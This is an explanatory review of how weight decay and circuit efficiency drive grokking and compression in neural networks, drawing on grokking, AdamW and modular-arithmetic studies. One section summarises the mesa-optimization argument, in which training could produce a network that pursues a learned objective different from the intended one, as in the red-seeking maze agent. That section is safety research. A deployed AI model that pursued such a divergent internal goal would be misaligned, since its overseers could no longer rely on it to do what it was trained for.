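# Weight decay, circuit efficiency and the pressure on large neural networks to compress

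## The argument that training compresses what a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them step by step until the network's outputs are close to the answers in a set of examples. The network can achieve this by storing each answer separately or by learning a rule that also works on examples outside the training set. Large networks often learn a rule even though they have room to store every answer. One family of explanations is that training itself favors compact solutions. The mechanism usually proposed is weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

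Training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. A network that chooses among several answers gives each one a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. If there are two possible answers and the correct one's logit is 2 points higher, the correct answer gets a probability of 88% and the loss is about 0.13. If it is 4 points higher, the probability is 98% and the loss is about 0.02. Widening this gap therefore keeps lowering the loss even after the network gets every training example right, and larger weights are an easy way to widen it. The parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights, measures how large the weights are. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues,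 2023) points out that the norm grows without limit when a network can separate the training classes perfectly and nothing keeps the weights small.

### Networks that can memorize and still generalize

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) made the puzzle famous with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and gave every training image a random label. No rule then connected images to labels, so a network could lower its training loss only by memorizing the labels. An Inception network (a standard image classifier) with about 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test images, which is chance. Trained on the true labels, without weight decay or data augmentation, the same architecture also reached 100% in training but classified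 85.75% of test images correctly. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of its settings.

A network is overparameterized if it has enough parameters to fit its training set exactly, even with random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labeling of n examples that consist of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth of what Inception had. The opposite condition is parameter scarcity, in which a network has too few parameters to store everything that would lower its loss and has to use them efficiently. Both conditions depend on the data as well as the network, so the same network can be overparameterized on a small dataset and short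 of parameters on a large one.

Classical learning theory is of little help here, because its guarantees depend on the capacity of the whole class of functions that a method can reach, and a class that can fit random labels has far too much capacity for them to apply. Newer accounts look at which solution training picks from the many that fit. Wilson (2025), for instance, explains the behavior by a flexible space of functions combined with a soft preference for simpler ones that agree with the data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that this relies on the authority of the older theory without having its theorems. They know of no theorem that ties the low norm or short description of a single model to good generalization, and they add that the length of a description depends on the language used. The objection seems right. The newer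 accounts may still be correct, but they rest on an assumption about which models are good, and for low norm in particular that assumption needs evidence.

Weight decay was an obvious possible source of the preference, and Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without it. Without data augmentation, removing decay lowered Inception's test accuracy from 86.03% to 85.75%. With augmentation, the run without decay scored slightly higher. AlexNet, an older image network, lost between one and two percentage points without decay. Inception could also fit the random labels with decay turned on, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization (any deliberate measure against overfitting) is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalization error. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels, though it fitted the true ones,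 which is roughly what one would expect if decay penalized memorizing much more than learning rules.

So weight decay cannot be the only thing that keeps these networks from merely memorizing. Implicit bias must also contribute. This is a training method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with equal training loss, without any explicit penalty. In linear models, for example, stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data if it starts from zero. Compression pressure is the broader term, and covers any feature of training that favors solutions with a shorter description over others with equal training loss. It is not obvious whether weight decay is a form of compression pressure.

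### What weight decay does to the weights

The older form of the idea is the L2 penalty, which adds the squared norm to the loss:

L_λ(w) = L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here w is the vector of all weights, L the ordinary loss, and λ the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient of the penalty is λw, so with a learning rate (step size) η one step becomes

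w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by 0.01% and then applies the usual gradient update.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) illustrates the effect with a single weight, w. Let the loss be (a/2)(w − c)², where c is the value that best fits the data and a sets how quickly the loss rises as w moves away from c. Under constant decay of strength λ, the weight settles at ac/(a + λ). It keeps 90% of its best-fit value when a is nine times λ, but only 10% when a is a ninth of λ. Decay therefore shrinks weights most when changing them has little effect on the loss. Among solutions with equal loss, the penalty alone determines which is preferred.

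That picture fits plain gradient descent. Most language models have instead trained with relatives of Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that under Adam the L2 penalty and weight decay come apart. The penalty enters through the gradient, so Adam divides it too. Take two weights of size 1 whose typical gradients are 10 and 0.1, and let λ be 0.01. Under the L2 penalty the pull toward zero is about 0.001 on one and 0.1 on the other, a hundredfold difference that has nothing to do with how large the weights are. Their remedy, AdamW, keeps the decay outside the division. In the notation of *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), the update is

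W ← W − η(Ĝ + λW), with Ĝ = M / (√V + ε)

where W is a matrix of weights, M a running average of its gradients, V a running average of their squares, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both weights in the example now feel the same pull of 0.01. On image classification the change improved Adam's test error by 15% in relative terms.

The fix makes it harder to say what training minimizes. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay once the optimizer rescales gradients unevenly, so AdamW does not minimize the loss plus a multiple of the squared norm. If the rescaling factors are held fixed, AdamW does minimize a penalized loss, but the penalty multiplies each squared weight by a factor proportional to its typical gradient size. The claim that training favors a small norm is therefore less precise for AdamW than for plain gradient descent,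 and it doesn't specify which norm. The same question applies to Muon, which adjusts whole weight matrices at once and keeps the same constant decay term. Apte reports that Muon has been replacing AdamW since 2025.

### From compression to learned search

In AI safety, interest in compression goes back largely to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without running a search. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through settings of the network's weights. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer.

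The objective a network learns may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behavior in training would look the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a red-seeking agent would navigate competently to the red objects instead of a door.

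One argument for why training might produce search is based on compression. Some tasks need a complicated policy, or mapping from situations to actions. Training methods tend to favor less complex solutions, so they should favor a compressed version of that policy. A search procedure is highly compressed because the network needs to contain only a way to find the right actions, rather than all of the actions themselves.

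Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network that has to output a path through one particular maze. If the maze is long and winding, a list of every turn is long, whereas a general path-finding algorithm has a short description however long the maze is. Training that selected strongly enough for short descriptions could therefore produce a network that solves all mazes, even though it trained on only one. Chess and Go have a similar structure, because a single strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, does well across an enormous number of positions. Random labels have no such structure, and Hubinger and colleagues expect a classifier trained on them to gain nothing from compression.

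They offered this tentatively, as theory without experiments. A method that looked for the shortest program might well find an optimizer, they wrote, but this is less clear for realistic training methods. Evolution has to specify a brain through a much smaller genome, which forces compression, whereas deep learning sets each weight directly. They also expected a penalty on computing time to work against learned search, since search shortens a policy's description but takes more computation at run time.

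The argument then depends on where the bias toward simplicity comes from. The version that Hubinger and colleagues posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, lists three sources. The first is explicit penalties, which include weight decay and architectural constraints such as making different parts of a network share weights. The second is implicit bias from the architecture, which may fit simple functions more readily even without a penalty. The third is limited capacity, since a small network has to "squeeze out" as much performance as it can from its parameters, and compressed policies use them best.

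The difference between the three pressures matters for safety because pressure from limited capacity weakens as models grow relative to their data, while pressure from explicit penalties and implicit bias need not. If a network learned to search only because it lacked the capacity for a large collection of heuristics, a bigger network might learn the heuristics instead, and scale would make learned search less likely. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, suggested much the same in the comments, writing that if a model were doing something like tree search, a larger model trained the same way might not. If weight decay or implicit bias favored search, the extra capacity would not protect against it.

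Later that year, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), asked in *Inductive biases stick around* why simplicity should still matter as models get larger. His answer relied on double descent, the observation that test error can rise as a model becomes just big enough to fit its training data and then fall again as it grows further. Since all the models past that point fit the data perfectly, he reasoned, the larger ones must do better because training finds simpler solutions in them. Shah was unconvinced that double descent occurs in most realistic settings. He also expected powerful AI systems to be "severely underparameterized", in which case the shortage of parameters would create the pressure to compress and the behavior of oversized models would hardly matter.

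### The argument in five premises

Weight decay offers a more specific answer to Hubinger's question than double descent does, because it comes with a mechanism. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one way of getting from inputs to outputs. A memorizing circuit stores training answers, while a generalizing circuit computes them by a rule. The argument needs five premises to conclude that weight decay selects generalizing circuits, including those that perform search, even when parameters are plentiful.

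1. General circuits reach the same loss at a lower parameter norm than memorizing ones. The main support comes from small networks that show grokking, generalization that arrives long after the training data have been fitted. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) reports that memorizing circuits get less efficient, in logit produced per unit of norm, as the dataset grows, while generalizing circuits do not.
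2. Training pushes the norm down. The decay term always does, but the gradient step can push the other way.
3. That push constrains the function the network computes, and not only the size of its training steps. In many modern layers one can halve all the weights and leave the output unchanged, so a smaller norm there need not mean a simpler function.
4. The push acts long enough, against weak enough competing gradients. At one part in ten thousand per step, a weight that no gradient sustains takes about 7,000 steps to halve, and a memorizing circuit that still lowers the loss has gradients to sustain it.
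5. Low norm goes with reusable algorithms, including search. The maze argument was about short descriptions, and small weights are a different property.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If weight decay affects only the step size, or acts too briefly, implicit bias could still favor general circuits, and the safety argument would have to depend on that bias instead. If low norm favors general rules but is not particularly connected to search, weight decay might explain why networks generalize without giving any reason to expect mesa-optimizers.

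The argument may also not apply to large language models, because it concerns networks with capacity to spare. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, much of which may appear only once in training. Apte notes that the largest models with published training methods were trained on tens of trillions of tokens, and that training data now far outnumber weights, which makes overfitting unlikely. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the storage capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter, and found that models memorize until that capacity fills and then begin to generalize. A shortage of parameters seems to create the pressure to compress here, without any need for weight decay.

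An experiment by D'Angelo and colleagues shows that the effect of weight decay depends on the ratio of data to training. They trained an image network for a fixed 5 million steps on datasets ranging from 10,000 images (about 500 passes) to 5 million (one pass). With many passes, weight decay lowered the network's test error even though the network still fit its training set perfectly. With a single pass, there was no gap between training and test performance, and weight decay seemed only to speed up training and make the result slightly more accurate.

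When text is scarce, language models can go back to training with more passes over the same data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a model with 300 million parameters on only 200 million tokens. The best run made sixteen passes with a weight decay of 1.6, compared with the customary 0.1. The best weight decay was even higher for larger models, which fits the suspicion that they were overfitting.

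## Grokking and the role of weight decay

The clearest cases of a network switching from memorizing answers to using a rule come from small networks that keep training long after they have fitted their data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Grokking* while training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic modulo a prime number. Modular arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The inputs represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. The network learned from a random part of the table of answers and had to fill in the rest.

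In the best-known run, a network was trained on half of the division table modulo 97. It got nearly every training example right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed close to chance until about 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalization grokking. The network had about 400,000 parameters for fewer than 5,000 training examples, so it had ample capacity to memorize them.

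Power and colleagues also compared training methods on a different table, which lists the results of combining permutations of five objects. Weight decay helped most. With it, the network needed less than half as many examples to generalize as it did with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights toward their random starting values instead of toward zero also helped, but less. They took this to mean that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of weight decay's benefit.

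### The algorithm for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network computes once it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. The network had no normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size and can cancel the effect of shrinking the weights. Shrinking this network's weights therefore changed its outputs.

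The network adds a and b by treating them as angles:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, converts a into cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b. Here w_k = 2πk/113, and k is one of a few whole numbers called key frequencies. The number a becomes a point on a circle at the angle w_k a. Adding 113 to a turns the point through k full circles and leaves it where it was, so the wrapping around comes for free.
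2. Call the two angles A = w_k a and B = w_k b. The middle layers add them by multiplying their cosines and sines:
   cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B, and
   sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B
3. For each possible answer c, which has the angle C = w_k c, the output layer computes
   cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over the key frequencies.

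Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 113. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, barely less than the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because the five cosines peak together only at the right answer.

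There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the logits. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, whereas deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues found some version of the same algorithm in every network they trained with weight decay that generalized.

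### Three phases of training

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could follow the rule and the memorized answers separately. Keeping only the key frequencies in the logits isolates the rule, and deleting them leaves mostly what the network has memorized. Training then falls into three phases:

- **Memorization (steps 0 to 1,400).** The training loss falls, and the key frequencies play no part in it.
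- **Circuit formation (steps 1,400 to 9,400).** The training and test losses hardly change. But the training loss with the key frequencies deleted goes up, so the network is relying more and more on the rule, even for examples it had memorized. The sum of squared weights falls.
- **Cleanup (steps 9,400 to 14,000).** The network loses its memorized answers, the sum of squared weights falls sharply, and the test loss suddenly drops.

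The sudden improvement on new examples thus comes at the end of a gradual change. The network has largely learned the rule before test accuracy rises. Accuracy presumably stays low until then because the memorizing circuit still adds arbitrary logits on pairs outside the training set.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, because both circuits fit the training data but the one that computes the rule does so with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* develops this into a theory of when each circuit dominates. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the network memorized and never generalized. Its training loss with the key frequencies deleted also didn't rise, which suggests that the generalizing circuit never formed. Weight decay therefore seems to help build the generalizing circuit as well as remove the memorizing one.

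Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also produced grokking without any weight decay, in all three runs at two of the three dropout rates. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, never produced grokking. Pressure toward smaller weights is evidently not enough, and how that pressure is distributed over the weights matters too. Nanda and colleagues suggest that dropout and weight decay both encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the trigonometric algorithm requires, while an L1 penalty favors using only a few.

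### A fast fit followed by a slow drift

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that small weight decay splits training into a fast phase and a slow one. They analyze gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in which the weights w move at the velocity

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

where F is the training loss. As long as the network makes sizable errors, ∇F is much larger than λw, and the weights follow nearly the same path as they would without decay. This brings them to a point where the training loss is minimal. In an overparameterized network such points form a continuous set, like the floor of a valley. On the floor ∇F vanishes and only the decay term still moves the weights. If decay pulls them up the side of the valley, the gradient quickly pushes them back, so what remains is a slide along the floor toward smaller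 norm. In the rescaled time s = λt, the slide follows

dw/ds = −P(w)w

where P(w) keeps only the part of w that points along the floor. The slide takes a time of order 1/λ, so halving the weight decay doubles it.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let the loss be (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and start at (4, 0). The fast phase leads to (3, −1), where the loss is zero. The loss depends only on the sum of the weights, so weight decay shrinks their difference unopposed, in proportion to e^(−λt). The weights drift toward (1, 1), the solution with the smallest norm.

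Whether the drift improves predictions depends on the task. In one experiment, Boursier and colleagues hid half the entries of a 20-by-20 matrix whose rows were all mixtures of three patterns, and trained a model that could represent up to ten patterns to fill them in. The model quickly fitted the visible entries but predicted the hidden ones badly. As its norm fell, all but three of its patterns faded, and it recovered the whole matrix. The model is a product of two matrices, and among products that fit the visible entries equally well, those with a smaller combined norm tend to use fewer patterns. The drift improved predictions because the true matrix also had few patterns.

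The theorem is only about optimization, and Boursier and colleagues point out that it doesn't by itself imply any improvement on new data. It also excludes classification tasks in which the network can separate the classes perfectly, such as modular addition with the usual loss, because the training loss then has no minimum at finite weights. The theorem is therefore a good analogy for what Nanda and colleagues observed, but it doesn't cover their network.

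### How long the delay lasts

If decay alone moves the weights after memorization, one can calculate how long grokking should take. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that the delay between memorizing and generalizing is proportional to

log(V_mem / V_post) / (ηλ)

where η is the learning rate, V_mem is the squared parameter norm when the network has memorized its data, and V_post the squared norm after it has grokked. The square affects the constant. Each step multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, so it multiplies the squared norm by about 1 − 2ηλ. Decay alone would then take log(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ) steps. At their learning rate of 0.001 this is 500 × log(V_mem/V_post)/λ, or equivalently 1,000 times the logarithm of the ratio of the norms themselves, divided by λ.

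To test the law, Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on half of the addition table modulo 97, with eight values of λ and ten random starting points for each. The last column below is calculated from the formula for decay alone, without fitting any parameters to the delays.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Average step of grokking | V_mem | V_post | Measured delay | Delay from decay alone |
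|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 | about 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 | about 4,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 | about 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 | about 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 | – | – |
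| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 | – | – |

The agreement is good from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1, where the measured delays imply constants between 434 and 625, against 500 for decay alone. Truong and colleagues also found that the squared norm shrinks by about 0.14% per step at λ = 1. Decay alone would shrink it by 0.2%, so the contraction is slower than under decay alone, as one would expect if the gradient counteracts decay to keep the logits on the training data large. Truong and colleagues instead compare the 0.14% with ηλ, which is 0.1% and is the rate at which decay shrinks the norm itself, and conclude that AdamW speeds up the contraction.

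The failures at the two ends of the sweep have different causes. With λ at 2 or more, decay is so strong that the network has trouble memorizing. At λ = 2, its norm when it fitted the data was already as low as it was later, and at λ = 5 it never fitted the data. With weak decay, the runs may have been too short. They lasted 15,000 steps, but if the norm ratio is the same as at λ = 0.1, the formula gives 97,000 steps for λ = 0.01 and almost a million for λ = 0.001. Decay had hardly had time to act in those runs, so the small difference between V_mem and V_post doesn't show that there was no low-norm solution.

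The law is less accurate when other things change. Truong and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.0001, a factor of 20, and grokking took about 120 times as long. Multiplication modulo 97 had a delay 3.5 times that of addition, though the logarithm of its norm ratio was only about a fifth larger. The law also takes both norms as given. It estimates how long the fall in norm should last, but doesn't explain why the network generalizes once the norm has fallen.

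### Other sweeps

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied λ for two kinds of network on addition modulo 97, with three runs per setting and up to 400,000 steps. Their plain feed-forward network, a stack of layers without attention or normalization, followed the 1/λ rule closely. Its average delay was 220,000 steps at λ = 0.0001, about 45,000 at 0.0005 and about 25,000 at 0.001, so the product of λ and the delay stayed between 22 and 25. At λ = 0.002 the network could no longer memorize its training data. The useful values of λ are much smaller than in the other sweep, mainly because this network used stochastic gradient descent instead of AdamW.

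In Manir and Rupa's transformer, the average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at λ = 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5, with no clear trend at higher values. At λ = 5, where every run by Truong and colleagues had failed, all three runs grokked, with the shortest average delay of the sweep (24,000 steps). But when Manir and Rupa made five runs at that setting, the average was 50,800 steps, the same as for five runs at λ = 1. This transformer had normalization layers, which may be why strong decay neither stopped it from learning nor sped it up. It was also four times as wide and trained on a smaller share of the table, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

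None of the transformer's runs grokked at λ = 0.01, but this may be because the runs were too short, not because grokking requires λ above some threshold. If the delay grows as 1/λ, the 203,000 steps at λ = 0.1 would become about two million at λ = 0.01, five times the length of the runs.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives the timescale exactly for linear models trained with momentum, a method in which each step repeats a fraction β of the previous one. Momentum makes a steady pull move the weights 1/(1 − β) times as far, so the slow phase has a timescale of (1 − β)/(ηλ) steps. Kim tested this on a small nonlinear network that learned addition modulo 17, using 27 combinations of η, λ and β. Among the runs that generalized before training ended, the number of steps needed grew almost exactly in proportion to this timescale (with an exponent of 1.01). All the runs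 started from the same random weights and used the same training examples.

Kim also shows why a falling norm is a poor measure of how much a model is changing. One of the linear models had 60 weights and 8 training examples. Eight independent directions in weight space affected its predictions on the training examples, 12 others affected only its predictions on new inputs, and 40 affected no predictions. Weight decay shrank the weights at the same rate along the last two groups of directions. So after such a model has fitted its data, most of the fall in norm can be irrelevant to generalization.

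### What follows for weight decay

Each sweep changed only λ, so we can be fairly confident that weight decay controls when these networks grok, at least over a range of moderate values. Too much decay can prevent both memorization and grokking.

The sweeps do not show that grokking requires weight decay. Power and colleagues used plain Adam without decay for their best-known run, which took almost a million steps, because they wanted to show how late generalization can begin. So when Nanda and colleagues' network failed to grok at λ = 0, that result applied only to that network and its 40,000 training steps. Kim also lists grokking without weight decay among the things the slow-drift mechanism cannot explain.

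These results are harder to apply to large models. The network that learned addition modulo 113 processed all of its roughly 3,800 training pairs at every step, for up to 40,000 steps, and a single compact algorithm solved its whole task. A large language model learns many tasks at once and may process most of its training text only once. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced delayed generalization outside arithmetic, on images, language and molecules, but the sweeps of λ described here all used small networks and small algorithmic tasks.

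## Circuit efficiency and dataset size

Weight decay controls when small networks grok, but the sweeps of λ don't explain why a rule should need smaller weights than a set of memorized answers. Varma, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a reason in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, whereas a rule covers new examples at no extra cost. Once the training set is large enough, the rule is the cheaper way to fit it. (Rohin Shah, one of the two lead authors, is the researcher who had debated with Hubinger where the pressure to compress comes from.)

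### Logit per unit of norm

A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by enlarging its weights, which enlarges its logits. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and they settle at the size where the two effects balance.

A network may contain two circuits that both give the right training answers. Suppose one produces a logit of 10 with a parameter norm of 20, and the other needs a norm of 40 to produce the same logit. They lower the loss equally, but the second has four times the squared norm, which is what weight decay penalizes. The network can keep its logits and reduce the penalty by relying more on the first circuit. The first circuit has higher circuit efficiency, meaning it produces a larger logit for a given parameter norm.

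How far the shift goes depends on how quickly logits grow with the weights. In a plain network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Let P_i be the norm that circuit i needs to produce logits of some standard size. Making those logits w_i times as large then takes a norm of w_i^(1/κ) P_i, and if all the circuits produce the same logits on the training data, the total to minimize is

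L(Σ w_i) + (λ/2) Σ w_i^(2/κ) P_i²

Varma and colleagues proved that this has two kinds of solution. If κ is 2 or more, strengthening a circuit never gets more expensive as it grows, so the most efficient circuit ends up producing all of the logit. If κ is below 2, each further increase costs more than the last, and the best solution is a mixture with

w_i ∝ P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ))

The proportions do not depend on λ. The theory assumes an L2 penalty, though the experiments used AdamW, which minimizes something slightly different.

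### The two-circuit simulation

On this account, grokking needs three ingredients:

1. Besides the memorizing circuit, there is a general circuit that also fits the training data.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. Training builds the general circuit more slowly.

To check that these are enough, Varma and colleagues simulated a network with only two circuits, each a fixed table of logits. Both tables gave the right answers on training examples. On test examples, the general table was still right, but the memorizing table gave high confidence to wrong answers. Training adjusted only the strength of each table, which was the product of two factors. The first factor started at zero. The gradient on each factor is proportional to the other, so a circuit learns slowly if its second factor starts small. The second factor started at 0.005 for the general circuit and 1 for the memorizing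 one. The norm P was 1 for the general circuit and 2 for the memorizing one, and κ was 1.2.

The memorizing circuit grew first, and the test loss stayed high. By about step 2,500 the general circuit had begun to grow noticeably. It then displaced the memorizing circuit, and the test loss and total norm fell. With κ = 1.2 the exponent in the formula is −3, so at the minimum the general circuit should be 2³ = 8 times as strong as the memorizing circuit.

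When the general circuit was the less efficient one, with a norm of 4, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned equally fast, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss. The simulation shows that the three ingredients can produce grokking, but it can't show that they do so in real networks, where the circuits have to form during training.

*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a task without a general circuit, a case Varma and colleagues did not simulate. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. The addition table modulo 97 is one, but most Latin squares have no underlying rule. Gu and colleagues proved that, for a large random Latin square, no learning method can reliably fill in any fixed share of the missing entries. They also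 trained 24 networks on randomly built squares with 97 symbols. All of them fitted their training entries, but none got more than 0.14% of the hidden entries right.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain the second ingredient by comparing a network trained on D examples with one trained on the same examples plus one more. If the second network were more efficient, it would also be a better solution for the original D examples, so training on those should have found it already. On average, therefore, efficiency can only stay the same or fall as the dataset grows.

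If a network already predicts a new example correctly, its weights don't have to change and its efficiency stays the same. Otherwise, it needs a larger parameter norm to fit the example, which lowers its efficiency. A general circuit predicts every new example correctly and a memorizing circuit almost never does, so memorizing becomes less efficient as the dataset size D grows, while the general circuit stays as efficient as before. With only a handful of examples, memorizing should be more efficient. The critical dataset size is the value of D at which the two are equally efficient.

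Some invented numbers illustrate the crossover. Suppose each memorized example adds 2 to the squared norm, so memorizing D examples takes a norm of √(2D), while the rule takes a norm of 50 for any D. The last column uses the mixture formula with κ = 1.2.

| Training examples (D) | Norm needed to memorize | Norm needed for the rule | Share of the logit from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 312 | 25 | 50 | 11% |
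| 800 | 40 | 50 | 34% |
| 1,250 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 60 | 50 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 89% |

The critical dataset size in this illustration is 1,250. Multiplying λ by ten multiplies both penalties by ten, so the crossover stays the same. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as it is above zero.

The illustration also suggests why accuracy might change abruptly when the mixture changes gradually. On a new example, the two circuits give different answers, and the network outputs the one with the larger logit. If each circuit's logit were the same size on every example, accuracy would jump from 0 to 100% at D = 1,250. Real logits vary between examples, so accuracy would probably be intermediate over a narrow range of dataset sizes.

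### Four tests on modular addition

Varma and colleagues tested their predictions on a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113, for which Nanda and colleagues had already worked out the general algorithm.

To test the first prediction, which concerned efficiency itself, Varma and colleagues needed networks with only one kind of circuit. They trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized. To get networks that used the general rule, they trained on large datasets and checked that the trigonometric algorithm accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. They then varied λ, the dataset size and the random seed. At a given logit size, the parameter norm rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the general ones, as the theory predicts.

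The results varied a lot between seeds, however. Among the general networks, a larger norm appeared to go with larger logits only in comparisons between runs with the same seed and dataset size. Varma and colleagues suggest that different starting weights lead to different versions of the same algorithm, for example with different key frequencies, and that some versions are more efficient than others. The memorizing networks varied even more in norm, and at the extremes some were more efficient than the general ones. So premise 1 of the argument holds here as a tendency that gets stronger with more data, with exceptions for some pairs of circuits.

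Random labels may also make memorizing look less efficient than it is on real data. In a real addition table, a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a network could store one answer for both. With completely random labels, it has to store the two answers separately.

The second and third predictions concern a network that has already grokked. If it continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, memorizing is more efficient, so the network should go back to it. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until test accuracy was perfect, then continued on a small subset of the same examples. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop was sharp, and the curves for different values of λ almost coincided. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, in modular arithmetic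 and combinations of permutations, and for most of them the transition point did not depend on λ.

This is probably the best evidence for the theory. Networks often forget old skills when they train on new material, but these networks lost the rule without seeing any. The loss is also hard to explain with a theory in which generalization is merely slow, because the networks had already learned the rule.

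The fourth prediction was less firm because, near the critical size, the theory allows a network to end up with either one circuit or a mixture of both. A mixture would lead to semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, and at least 6 of the 200 clearly ended in this state. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million passes and stayed there for another 10 million. Then the norm suddenly dropped and accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because training had found a more efficient version of the rule.

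The critical size also depended on where training started. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached a test accuracy of roughly 70%. Networks that started from the full rule still had that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 examples. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns. In related experiments, networks that started from the rule always reached a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution. Weight decay may favor one circuit without ensuring that training finds it.

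### Separating the critical size from slow training

Later experiments have found other thresholds, but differences in training time can explain much of the disagreement. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained plain feed-forward networks on modular addition and division with 384 combinations of settings. Nearly all the combinations with λ of 1 or more grokked, compared with fewer than 60% at λ = 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorization is a stable end state below a critical λ of about 1.

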